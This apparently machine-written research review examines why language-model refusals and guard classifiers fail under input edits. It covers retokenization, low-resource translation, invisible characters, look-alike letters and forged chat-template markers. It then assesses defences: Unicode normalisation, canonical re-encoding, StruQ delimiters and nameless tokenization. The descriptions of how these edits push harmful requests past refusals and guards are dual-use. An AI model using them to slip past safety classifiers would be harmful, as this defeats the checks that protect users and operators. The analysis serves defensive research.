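Most of the extra refusals disappeared when the feed-forward outputs stayed the same, so the copied information seems to have acted largely through those networks. But the result varied between models, and on Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the feed-forward outputs removed less than a fifth of the change in refusal evidence. Restoring randomly chosen later feed-forward layers also removed much of the effect, which suggests that many layers contribute to it.

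An edit could therefore keep the model from reading the content, by disturbing the attention that carries information about harm, or from acting on it, by weakening the later writing.

### Moving towards the boundary is not crossing it

*Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo et al., 2025) found that adding end-of-sequence tokens moves both harmful and benign inputs closer to the refusal boundary. This movement alone can't explain why a model starts answering a harmful request.

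Suppose that an edit multiplies every score by a factor c between 0 and 1:

s′ = c·s

Multiplying a score by a positive c does not change its sign. With c = 0.25, a harmful request's score falls from 4 to 1, and the model still refuses it. A benign request's score rises from −4 to −1, and the model still answers it. Both requests have lost three quarters of their margin, but the model's behaviour changes only if something else happens, such as a further shift, a moved threshold or randomness in generation.

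A shift subtracts a fixed amount d after the shrinkage, so that s′ = c·s − d. With d = 1.5, the harmful request ends at −0.5, so the model answers it, and the benign one ends at −2.5. Any harmful request with an original score below d/c, which is 6 here, crosses the boundary. A shift without shrinkage would not match the finding, because it would move benign inputs further from the boundary.

If the threshold moves, the model refuses only at a higher score. For example, if the edit raises the threshold from 0 to 1.5, a harmful request with a score of 1 no longer triggers a refusal. A chat model has no threshold setting like a guard's, but its later layers might respond less strongly to the same score when the input is unusual. This would produce the same behaviour as the shift, but the change would happen after the layer where researchers measure the score, not before it.

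Randomness matters because chat models often choose each word by sampling from a probability distribution. Suppose that the probability of refusal follows the logistic curve:

p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A score of 4 gives a 98.2 per cent chance of refusal, and a score of 1 gives 73.1 per cent. Shrinkage alone would therefore raise the chance of an answer to the harmful request from 1.8 to 26.9 per cent. If a study generates eight independent responses and records a failure when any of them answers the request, the same shrinkage would raise the failure rate from about 14 to 92 per cent.

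| What the edit does | Harmful request, starting at 4 | Benign request, starting at −4 | Benign margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks scores, no randomness | 1, refused | −1, answered | 1 |
| Shrinks scores and shifts them by −1.5 | −0.5, answered | −2.5, answered | 2.5 |
| Shrinks scores and raises the threshold to 1.5 | 1, answered | −1, answered | 2.5 |
| Shrinks scores, with random sampling | 1, answered 26.9% of the time | −1, refused 26.9% of the time | 1 |

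The last column gives a testable prediction. If the edit brings both groups closer to the boundary, the model should sometimes refuse edited benign requests that it used to answer. On the logistic curve, the benign request's chance of refusal rises from 1.8 to 26.9 per cent with shrinkage alone, but only to 7.6 per cent when the edit also shifts the scores or raises the threshold.

Group averages can also mislead. Suppose the scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 2.3 per cent fall below zero. If an edit divides every score by four, the average becomes 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, and the same 2.3 per cent remain below zero. If the average falls to 1 but the standard deviation stays at 2, the share below zero rises to 31 per cent. The average moves equally far towards the boundary in both cases, so telling them apart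 requires the scores of individual inputs before and after the edit.

Translating a harmful prompt can change whether a model refuses it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of training data, but only 43.9 per cent in languages with little. A direction learned from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages.

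However, the scores of harmful prompts had fallen, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse. The models still refused less than 10 per cent of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, which is more consistent with a shift towards answering than with equal shrinkage on both sides of the refusal boundary. For a classifier based on the same direction, one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

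### Changing the tokens and keeping the text

Unlike translation or inserted text, retokenization keeps the text identical, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from how the text is divided into tokens. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) used retokenization to study refusal in OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model. They tested random retokenizations and targeted ones, selected for making the model more likely to comply. Their probing and steering experiments cover only this model.

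The researchers fitted two linear probes to the residual stream at the last token of canonically tokenized prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful from benign prompts, and the topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. The researchers then applied both probes, without refitting them, to random and targeted retokenizations of 63 held-out harmful prompts. The random retokenizations had as many extra tokens as the targeted ones, to separate the effect of breaking up the text from the effect of choosing particular breaks.

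| Probe accuracy on 63 harmful prompts | Canonical | Random retokenization | Targeted retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probe | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.317 |
| Topic probe | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.587 |

Random retokenization made both probes less accurate. When the token breaks were instead chosen to weaken refusal, the refusal probe got 18 fewer of the 63 prompts right than under random retokenization, but the topic probe got one more right. The topic probe beat the 0.35 accuracy of always guessing the most common topic, so the model still represented a good deal about the subject of the prompts when the refusal signal had largely gone.

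The damage depends on what the retokenization targets, so the refusal signal is not necessarily more fragile than other information. In an earlier set of runs, Wolf and colleagues chose retokenizations to disrupt the topic probe instead. The topic probe then failed on 36 of the 49 prompts it had classified correctly, while the refusal probe still placed about 90 per cent of all 63 prompts on the harmful side.

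Under the targeted retokenizations, 43 of the 63 test prompts, all of them harmful, crossed to the benign side of the probe's boundary, so the effect goes beyond shrinkage. The model's behaviour also changed. It was tested on a larger set of 200 harmful prompts, always choosing the most probable next token to remove randomness. It gave no unsafe responses to the canonical versions but gave unsafe responses to 40.0 per cent of the targeted ones. Random sampling raised this only to 45.8 per cent, so randomness explains little of the failure.

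Retokenization evidently moves different prompts by different amounts. If it moved them all equally, the prompts with the smallest original margins would cross the boundary first. But the model's refusal margin on the canonical prompt predicted which prompts would fail no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.485. The probe's margin on the retokenized prompt predicted this much better, with an AUC of 0.85, but that margin is measured after the damage has occurred. Wolf and colleagues did not recalculate either figure after correcting an error in their evaluation.

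It is less clear whether retokenization removes the refusal signal or moves it to another direction. Wolf and colleagues argue that the signal is absent, because a refitted probe did no better on the original model. However, they refitted it on canonical prompts, so it was essentially the same probe. Testing whether the signal moved would require fitting a probe on retokenized prompts.

### Restoring the refusal signal

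If the model fails because the refusal signal is too weak, adding the signal back should restore refusal. Wolf and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and benign canonical prompts at layer 16 of the model's 32 layers. They scaled this direction to its average strength in canonical harmful prompts, then added it while the model responded to the 80 targeted retokenizations that had produced unsafe responses.

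The model then refused in 78.7 per cent of cases, and the share of unsafe responses fell to 5.0 per cent. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5 per cent of responses unsafe. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal when they received the right signal. This is consistent with the pathway Weng and colleagues describe, in which later feed-forward networks turn information about harm into refusal evidence.

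The 80 starting cases probably include some that were not real failures. Llama Guard 3 labeled which responses were unsafe, and when the researchers checked 56 responses labeled unsafe in the earlier runs by hand, only 39 complied with the harmful request. This makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it can't easily explain the large difference between the refusal direction and the random one.

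The experiment also can't show whether retokenization removed the model's recognition of harm or only its tendency to refuse. Wolf and colleagues read their probes at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal, and adding either the harm signal or the refusal signal can make a model refuse. A probe at the last token of the user's text would help separate the two.

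Adding the direction also made the model refuse 55.0 per cent of benign prompts in the earlier runs, so many of the restored refusals may reflect a general push towards refusing any request. Adding it as a safeguard would block a large share of legitimate requests, and Wolf and colleagues present it only as evidence about the mechanism. For a defence, they trained the model to respond consistently to different tokenizations of the same prompt.

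## Whether classifiers fail by the same mechanism as refusing models

Retokenization can strip a chat model of most of its refusal signal while leaving the subject of the prompt readable inside it. A guard model might fail in the same way when someone inserts tokens into its input. The argument for a shared mechanism has three premises and a conclusion:

- Developers fine-tune guard models from the same kinds of language model that they train to refuse.
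- A guard forms its verdict at a late position in the text, and so does a chat model deciding whether to refuse.
- Inserted tokens can disturb the vector at that position while leaving the content legible.
- Therefore, an edit that stops a chat model from refusing should also flip a guard's verdict.

If classifiers and refusing models fail by the same mechanism, edits that defeat a chat model will tend to defeat the guard classifier in front of it too, so the guard adds little protection. If the mechanisms differ, the guard may catch attacks that the model misses, but making one more robust may not help the other.

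### What a guard inherits from its parent model

A classifier "fine-tuned from a similar model" may start from either an instruction-tuned or a pre-trained model. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the generative version of Qwen3Guard starts from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which already refuse many harmful requests. The streaming version, like Llama Guard 4, starts from a pre-trained model.

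A guard built from a checkpoint that predates refusal training can't inherit the mechanism that produces refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) looked for that mechanism by copying blocks of weights from aligned models into their base models. In the model families it studied, refusal depended largely on the feed-forward networks, particularly in the middle layers. Even a guard that starts with these weights may not keep them through further training, which for the generative Qwen3Guard used over 1.19 million labelled examples.

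A weaker version of the premise still holds. Weng and colleagues found that base models already recognise much of the harm, so a guard and a chat model could share that recognition even if each learned separately how to respond to it. An edit that disrupts recognition would then affect both models, while one that disrupts only the response might affect the chat model alone. Shared ancestry is therefore a better reason to expect both models to miss the harm in the same text than to expect both to recognise it but respond wrongly.

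### Where each classifier gathers its evidence

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a linear probe predicts with high accuracy whether a reasoning model will refuse, using only the vector at the last token before the answer. However, the probe learned from harmful prompts that the model refused and from harmless prompts, so it may detect harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, so their work is better evidence that the refusal signal is at the end of the prompt.

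How closely a classifier resembles this depends on its design:

| Classifier | Where it gathers the evidence | How it produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generative guard | The last position before the label | Writes a word, using the model's ordinary output layer |
| Streaming Qwen3Guard, user's prompt | The reserved token that closes the user's turn | A classification head |
| Streaming Qwen3Guard, response | Every token of the response | A classification head, with a flag after two suspect tokens in a row |
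| Encoder such as LeanGuard | One vector that represents the whole text | Linear output layers |
| Anthropic's probe | Every token, averaged over neighbouring tokens | A linear function of vectors from all layers |

A generative guard is the closest match to a refusing model because it generates its label the same way a chat model generates the first word of a refusal. The streaming guard's verdict on a prompt also depends on a single late token position, but a separate head computes it.

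*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, a classifier built from the encoder ModernBERT, which condenses the whole text into one vector. In an encoder, every token can draw on every other, so an inserted token can alter the vectors of the words before it as well as those after it. In a generative model, the vectors before the insertion stay the same. A single disturbance to LeanGuard's one vector could still change the verdict, but an inserted token can also affect that vector through the words before it.

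Information in the streaming guard flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text added after a harmful passage can't change the scores that the response head has already computed for that passage. A generative guard reads the complete response before choosing a label, so text added after the passage can affect that label.

Anthropic's probe also scores text as it arrives. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the average score over a window of 16 tokens:

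z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose every token in a harmful passage scores 2 and the threshold is 1. If one inserted token scores −6, the average over a 16-token window falls only to 1.5, and the probe still flags the passage. In use, the team replaces the window with a running average, which takes less computation. Averaging protects against a single unusual score, but not against an edit that changes the vectors of the harmful words.

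These differences seem to affect which inputs a classifier gets wrong. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two separate guard models gave to jailbreak attempts. The probe reads the protected model's own vectors. Although all three classifiers had learned from similar data, the probe's ranking of the attempts agreed less with a guard model's ranking than the two guard models' rankings agreed with each other. A classifier that uses a model's internals therefore need not make the same errors as other language models.

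### From a disturbed vector to a flipped verdict

There is better evidence for chat models than for guards that an edit can disturb the decision while leaving the content detectable. In Zhang and colleagues' invisible-character experiment, harmful content remained detectable across the prompts as a group, but not clearly in the prompts that the guards missed.

Some verdict flips also have a cause that probably doesn't apply to chat models. Adding a refusal sentence can flip a guard's verdict because the guard learned to associate refusals with the label "unharmful". A chat model's task is to respond to a request rather than label it, so this association should not make it more likely to comply.

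Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need another assumption, that the disturbance pushes both decisions in the same direction. Let δ be the change that an edit makes to the late vector, w_r the direction that controls refusal and w_g the direction that controls the guard's verdict. The two scores change by

w_r · δ and w_g · δ

Suppose, generously, that δ is the same in both models. If the guard relies on harmfulness, the cosine similarity of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues reported would give, for example, w_r = (1, 0) and w_g = (0.1, 0.995). An edit with δ = (−3, 0) then lowers the refusal score by 3 but the guard's score by only 0.3. An edit with δ = (−3, −3) lowers them by 3 and about 3.3. Edits that disturb the same position can therefore defeat one model or both, depending on the direction of δ.

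### Whether reasoning protects a guard

Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before their label, which might let them correct an initial mistake. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tests this idea indirectly. It introduces ResponseGuard, which writes no reasoning, and compares it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which does. When Na generated the reasoning guard's chain five times for the same input, any two chains led to the same verdict in 97.5 per cent of text cases and 92.2 per cent of image cases. Longer chains were no more likely to be correct.

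The verdict therefore seems largely settled before the guard starts writing. If so, an edit that corrupts the guard's initial state will probably corrupt the verdict too. The LeanGuard study also suggests that the verdict is settled early. Na fitted a probe to a reasoning guard's vectors at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Guards trained from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning also had almost identical F1 scores, 81.35 and 81.42.

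However, the agreement rate can be high even if the verdict is uncertain for some inputs. If the verdict were fixed for 95 per cent of inputs and a coin toss for the other 5 per cent, two chains would disagree on 2.5 per cent, which is the rate observed. Reasoning might matter most for those borderline cases, which are also the easiest to flip. Neither study inserted text, so the agreement rate can't show how a chain responds to an edit.

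The direct evidence offers little support for relying on reasoning as a defense. In Feng and colleagues' tests, added refusals flipped more verdicts from GuardReasoner 8B than from similarly sized Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, which write no reasoning. The models differed in training data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Qwen3-8B also followed misleading, spelled-out role markers more often when it could reason about them.

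### A label is easier to corrupt than an answer

A classifier learns to match labels, so the balance of those labels helps set its boundary between safe and unsafe. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the guard model reclassified some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe.

A chat model has to answer as well as refuse, and the pressure to be useful affects what it refuses in a way that has no counterpart in a classifier. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3Guard's safety verdict as the only reward. In the mode without written reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3 per cent, while the share of responses that WildGuard judged safe still rose from 64.7 to 98.1 per cent.

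The difference matters most when an edit makes a prompt hard to understand. A guard that can't make sense of the prompt may find no harm in it and output "safe", which is enough to flip the verdict. A chat model that can't make sense of it may not refuse either, but it also can't give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of disguising text cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. Those questions were not harmful requests, but the result shows that disguising a prompt can make the answers less accurate, and that the size of the drop varies.

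We should therefore expect more edits to fool classifiers than to extract harmful answers. Chatbot companies should worry about edits that a small guard model can't interpret but a larger chat model can. On online platforms, the readers are people, who can often read broken words or look-alike letters without effort. An edit can therefore let a harmful post through even if it works only because the classifier can't understand the text.

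### How far the errors coincide

Karne measured how often guard models and refusing models fail on the same requests, using rewording instead of inserted tokens. Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. For 344 of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused the blunt wording but answered a softer one. Llama Guard 3, with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, missed 321 of those 344.

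That overlap looks less remarkable once we know that Llama Guard 3 missed 85 per cent of all the indirectly worded requests. It would have missed most of any group. A fairer comparison is between the indirect requests that Gemma answered and those that it refused:

| Guard | Missed among the 344 | Missed when Gemma answered (%) | Missed when Gemma refused (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
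| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 96 | 74 | 22 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 53 | 37 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 45 | 37 | 8 |

The last three columns cover all 647 indirect versions. Every guard did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, so the errors coincide more often than they would by chance. When Karne pooled the guards, the pattern held within each broad category of harm, so Gemma probably wasn't just answering the milder categories. But the difference is much smaller than readers might expect from "321 of 344", especially for gpt-oss-safeguard.

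Karne repeated the comparison with Qwen3-32B as the chat model, which gives a rough test of whether a common origin makes errors coincide. If it does, Qwen3Guard's errors should match Qwen3-32B's more closely than Gemma's. Instead, Qwen3Guard caught refused requests 2.1 times as often as answered ones with Gemma, and only 1.4 times as often with Qwen3-32B. The ratio fell for all four guards, partly because Qwen3-32B answered more requests, but there is no sign that models with a common origin share more errors.

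The better evidence for a common weakness comes from measurements inside the models. Karne found that softer wording weakens the internal harm signal in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard. When a blunt request was replaced with the softer version that Gemma answered, the signal fell by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard. The sizes of these drops aren't comparable because each is measured on that model's own scale, but both models evidently treated blunt wording as a sign of harm.

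### Why shared errors do not prove a shared mechanism

Two systems with nothing in common can make the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose that half of the requests in a test are easy and half are hard. A guard misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones, and a chat model wrongly answers the same proportions. Within each half, their errors are unrelated. Each system fails on 40 per cent of requests overall, so independent errors would coincide on 16 per cent. The actual figure is

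0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.25

or 25 per cent, without any shared mechanism.

Joint failures of real safeguards are also hard to interpret. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models that judged 560 agent actions needing to be blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. They missed 5.2 per cent in common, compared with about 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The difficulty of the actions explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the association between judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that safeguards fail together largely because some requests are harder than others.

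Karne's design partly removes this problem by keeping the intent of each request fixed. But softer wording can make harm harder for any reader to recognise. Both systems could also learn the same shortcut from training data if most of the harmful examples are blunt. A chat model can also learn a guard's mistakes when developers use the guard's verdicts as a reward. In each case, both systems would err on the same requests, but their internal computations could be quite different.

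Karne changed the guard's verdict by shifting its internal vectors towards those produced by blunter wording, but did not run the same intervention on the chat model, so the paper treats the result as consistent with its explanation rather than as proof.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could start by comparing the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with the generative guard that the Qwen Team trained from it. A second pair from another family would show whether the result is specific to Qwen. To test directly whether guards' weakness comes from refusal training, researchers could also train two new guards on identical labels, one from a chat model and one from its base model. If it does, the guard built from the chat model should share more of that model's failures.

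Both members of a pair would receive the same harmful requests and matched benign ones, each in five versions:

| Version | What it controls for or tests |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The original refusal and verdict scores |
| A trivial change in spacing | Noise from an almost unchanged input |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | The effect of adding any text |
| A reserved token | The effect of a real structural marker |
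| The same marker in ordinary tokens | The effect of the marker's appearance |

For the guard, the researchers would record the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. For the chat model, they could use the refusal evidence score from Weng and colleagues, and also check whether the model still understands the request. If the two models share a mechanism, the prompts whose refusal scores fall most should also show the largest falls in the guard's score. This relationship should remain after subtracting the placebo effects and comparing only prompts with similar scores in plain text, because otherwise differences in difficulty could produce it. The benign prompts would show whether an edit weakens only the response to harm.

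The decisive step is an intervention. In each model, the researchers would find the directions that carry the lost signal and restore only that part of the vector:

h′ = h_edited + UUᵀ(h_plain − h_edited)

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, and the vectors come from matching template tokens after the user's text. An experiment that restored only one direction could miss a mechanism that both models share. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse through several directions, and jailbreak prompts weakened the first five by 10 to 58 per cent.

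The researchers would then use the directions found in the chat model to repair the guard, and vice versa. Fine-tuning can rotate a model's internal directions, so they would first need to fit a map between the two models using unrelated harmless prompts. As a control, they would use the same number of random directions, scaled to produce a change of the same size.

If the chat model's directions restored most of the guard's lost score, the guard's directions restored refusal in the chat model, and random directions did neither, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism. If each model recovered only with its own directions, the edit would be defeating them in different ways. If no set of late directions worked in the guard, the edit may have stopped it from processing the content earlier. If reserved tokens affected only the chat model, the guard probably gives those tokens less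 weight, though the two models could still share other mechanisms.

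## Cleaning the input and changing the tokenizer

An inserted character can't flip a verdict if software removes it before the classifier runs, whatever mechanism the flip would have used. Input normalisation does this by rewriting the input into a standard form. The operator decides which inputs count as equivalent and chooses a function N that sends them all to one of their number:

N(x) = N(y) whenever x and y are equivalent

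The classifier then scores N(x) instead of x. Equivalent inputs reach it as the same text, so they get the same verdict (apart from the server noise that placebos measure). For example, if someone puts an invisible character in the middle of "tokenizer" and N deletes invisible characters, BERT receives the same eleven identifiers as it does without the character.

The hard part is choosing which texts to treat as equivalent. N can safely erase a difference only if it never matters to a reader. A broader definition of equivalence blocks more edits but also merges more texts that legitimately differ.

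### Unicode forms and look-alike letters

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, often allows several encodings of the same text. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium defines four normal forms that remove such differences. NFC joins the letter and accent into one character, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones.

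NFC neutralises edits that only re-encode accented letters, and it leaves almost all legitimate text intact. NFKC neutralises more edits, but it can change the meaning of text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC and NFKD most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers.

None of the four Unicode normalisation forms merges the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, because the two are different letters. Normalisers need a separate table for look-alikes, and a larger table can be worse. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared two tables on nine detectors of AI-written text, which perform a different task from safety classifiers. A hand-picked table of 47 pairs covered 61.8 per cent of the substituted characters, while Unicode's full list covered 98.0 per cent.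 But the full list also altered 15 per cent of unedited documents, against 3 per cent for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. Some of its replacements are wrong, such as a lower-case L for a character that looks like a capital I.

Either table would also garble text written in Russian or Greek. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) describes a sanitiser (a program that cleans untrusted text) that reduces this risk by replacing Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin-script words.

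### Invisible characters

Deleting invisible characters neutralises edits that break up words without changing how they look. Shill and Nandi combined this step with the short look-alike table and NFKC. This exactly restored 97 per cent of the documents with invisible insertions, and the rest differed only because NFKC had changed characters in the originals. Invisible characters had made one detector flag 98.5 per cent of human-written documents as AI-written, but after cleaning it flagged 1.0 per cent.

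These documents were all in English, where deleting invisible characters does little damage, but other languages need some of them. In a discussion of web standards, ebraminio (2016) pointed out that the Persian words for "bodies" and "lonely" differ only by an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner. Several Indian scripts also use joining characters. So do emoji, and a family emoji without its joiners appears as separate people.

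*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) therefore recommends removing the specific patterns that hide data, not whole categories of characters. A normaliser could keep joiners in Persian words and between emoji but delete them between Latin letters. Another such rule could delete runs of variation selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between versions of a symbol. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that Unicode forbid these runs, which would let software delete them without harming valid text.

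### How much cleaning helps

Khan and P tested two sanitisers that clean text before it reaches Laya, an encoder built on ModernBERT that chooses among named options, such as positive or negative. They wrote the narrow sanitiser after looking at only four of their thirteen types of edit, and the broad one with all thirteen in mind. The broad sanitiser applies NFKC normalisation, deletes all invisible formatting characters, replaces look-alike characters and removes sentences that seem to dictate the answer. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that each group of edits flipped.

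| Edit | No cleaning | Narrow sanitiser | Broad sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode changes | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Inserted sentences that name an option | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| Long passages of filler | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

Neither sanitiser measurably changed Laya's accuracy on unedited text, but the 566 synthetic test items may include few of the texts that such rules damage. The gap between the two sanitisers on Unicode changes shows how much a sanitiser's effectiveness depends on which changes its designer anticipated.

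Inserted sentences and the refusals that flip WildGuard's verdicts are harder to remove because they consist of ordinary words. A rule that deletes them also deletes similar sentences that belong in the text. Cleaning restored none of the documents in which Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms.

Operators should normalise the text that a classifier scores, but not necessarily the text it trains on. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of normalising each separately, on another detector of AI-written text. The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts the detector caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, on a benchmark that includes edited texts.

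| Training text | Raw text at test time | Normalised text at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Normalised | 79.5 | 94.5 |

Normalising the training data turned many edited examples into exact duplicates of the originals, which the team's software discarded, so the detector never learned to handle those edits. Cleaning the input at test time helped with only two of the benchmark's twelve classes of input, look-alike letters and invisible spaces.

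The order of the cleaning steps also matters. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants that deletes zero-width characters in its third step. In its fifth step, the framework inserts one before any line of three backticks so that untrusted text can't close a quoted block early. Another program that later deletes zero-width characters would remove that protection.

### Re-encoding identifiers

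Canonical re-encoding normalises the token identifiers instead of the characters. Software decodes the identifiers it receives into a string, then encodes the string again:

new identifiers = encode(decode(old identifiers))

Converting the input tokens back to text and tokenizing it again restores the standard split, so "token", "ize" and "r" become "token" and "izer". This neutralises retokenization. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that retokenization makes both guard models and chat models more likely to let harmful requests through. Only servers that accept token identifiers need this step.

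Re-encoding preserves the characters of ordinary text, but it can create a forged turn marker. If a message contains a marker spelled in ordinary tokens, decoding produces the marker's characters, and a standard tokenizer then encodes them as the real reserved token. Re-encoding therefore needs an encoder that can't produce reserved tokens, and it should cover only the message, not the template around it.

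### Filtering out delimiters

Many systems search a message for the written forms of reserved tokens before tokenizing it. They can strip these markers, mask them with a placeholder or escape them by swapping in full-width look-alikes. All three methods neutralise typed markers, but they also damage legitimate text that contains them, such as a server log, a bug report or a tutorial on chat templates.

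Deleting one marker can also join the characters on either side into a new one. If a filter escapes a marker by replacing its characters with full-width ones, running NFKC afterward restores the marker, because NFKC converts full-width characters back to ordinary ones.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an early defence that uses reserved delimiters and a filter to separate a developer's instruction from untrusted data, such as an email the model has to summarise. An older format marked the parts with hash signs, a word such as "instruction" and a colon. StruQ replaces these with five new reserved tokens and deletes the tokens' written forms from the data, repeating the deletion until nothing changes. It also deletes pairs of hash signs, because imitation delimiters built from them sometimes worked. Deleting these pairs breaks headings in Markdown, a common format for plain-text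 documents.

A new token starts without a learned vector, and fine-tuning alone did not produce usable ones, so Chen and colleagues copied each token's vector from the ordinary text it replaced. They then trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. This reduced the success rate of hand-written injections from as high as 96 per cent to at most 2 per cent. The strongest automatically optimised injections still succeeded in 58 per cent of cases on a Llama model.

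The reserved tokens had little measurable effect on this result. With the filter and training in place, the strongest hand-written delimiter attack succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, whether the delimiters were reserved tokens or plain text. Kanwat found much the same on Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters. Text that imitated the guard's prompt got past it in 75.0 per cent of cases, and in 76.8 per cent when reserved boundary tokens surrounded the content. After the guard was trained to resist such text, the boundary tokens changed the rate by less than a percentage point, although they did help against an attacker who could see the guard's scores. A guard apparently has to be trained on what boundary tokens mean before they can protect it.

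Chen and colleagues say that StruQ doesn't suit open-ended chatbots, because users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data. A safety classifier doesn't have this problem, since it can treat the whole message as data.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, keeps reserved identifiers out of messages without deleting any text. It removes the written form that a message could use to produce a reserved token, but keeps the token's identifier and vector. The method splits the tokenizer's work between two components.

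The content encoder handles ordinary text. A standard tokenizer checks the text against a table of added tokens, which includes the reserved markers, before running the subword model. To make this encoder, Yang and colleagues save the tokenizer to a file, empty the table, remove the post-processor that adds sentence markers, and reload the file. The subword model and vocabulary stay the same.

The template layer writes the real markers in four steps:

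1. It fills the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message.
2. It cuts the result wherever the template itself wrote a reserved marker.
3. It inserts the identifiers of those markers directly.
4. It puts the messages back and sends everything between the markers to the content encoder in the longest possible pieces.

Long pieces matter because a cut at the edge of a message could change how the neighbouring words split into tokens.

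In the original tokenizer, text can become one of the template's reserved identifiers only through the table or the post-processor. The subword model can't produce one, because it only assembles entries from its own vocabulary. The content encoder has neither the table nor the post-processor, so it meets the condition for an unforgeable channel.

The argument does not depend on what the message contains, so it covers strings that nobody has thought to test. It also covers pieces that combine template text and message text.

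A BERT classifier's subword vocabulary contains the separator token, so the protection would come instead from the pre-tokenizer, which splits off the square brackets before the subword model looks up the word.

Yang and colleagues also tested nameless tokenization on their 16,415 altered markers. The standard protective option reduced the share of markers that produced a reserved identifier from 27.3 to 5.1 per cent, though the share was still 18.3 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B. With nameless tokenization, none of the markers produced one. Filters that listed the markers also blocked all of them, so the advantages of nameless tokenization over filtering are the proof and less damage to the text.

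### What each method costs

Yang and colleagues measured that damage by giving five chat models blocks of text containing the models' own markers. The models had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with the word "redacted". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Treatment of the message | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
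|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The models do badly without any defence because copying a marker means producing the reserved identifier, which can end their turn. Masking and escaping help only with tasks that don't need the marker's exact text, and on redaction they do slightly better than nameless tokenization. The test blocks are artificial, so the results don't show how often real messages would be affected.

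Nameless tokenization has almost no effect on performance on ordinary text. It produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer for every prompt without an attack. Average accuracy on three routine language tasks fell from 89.1 to 88.9 per cent, which the team attributes to noise in one model.

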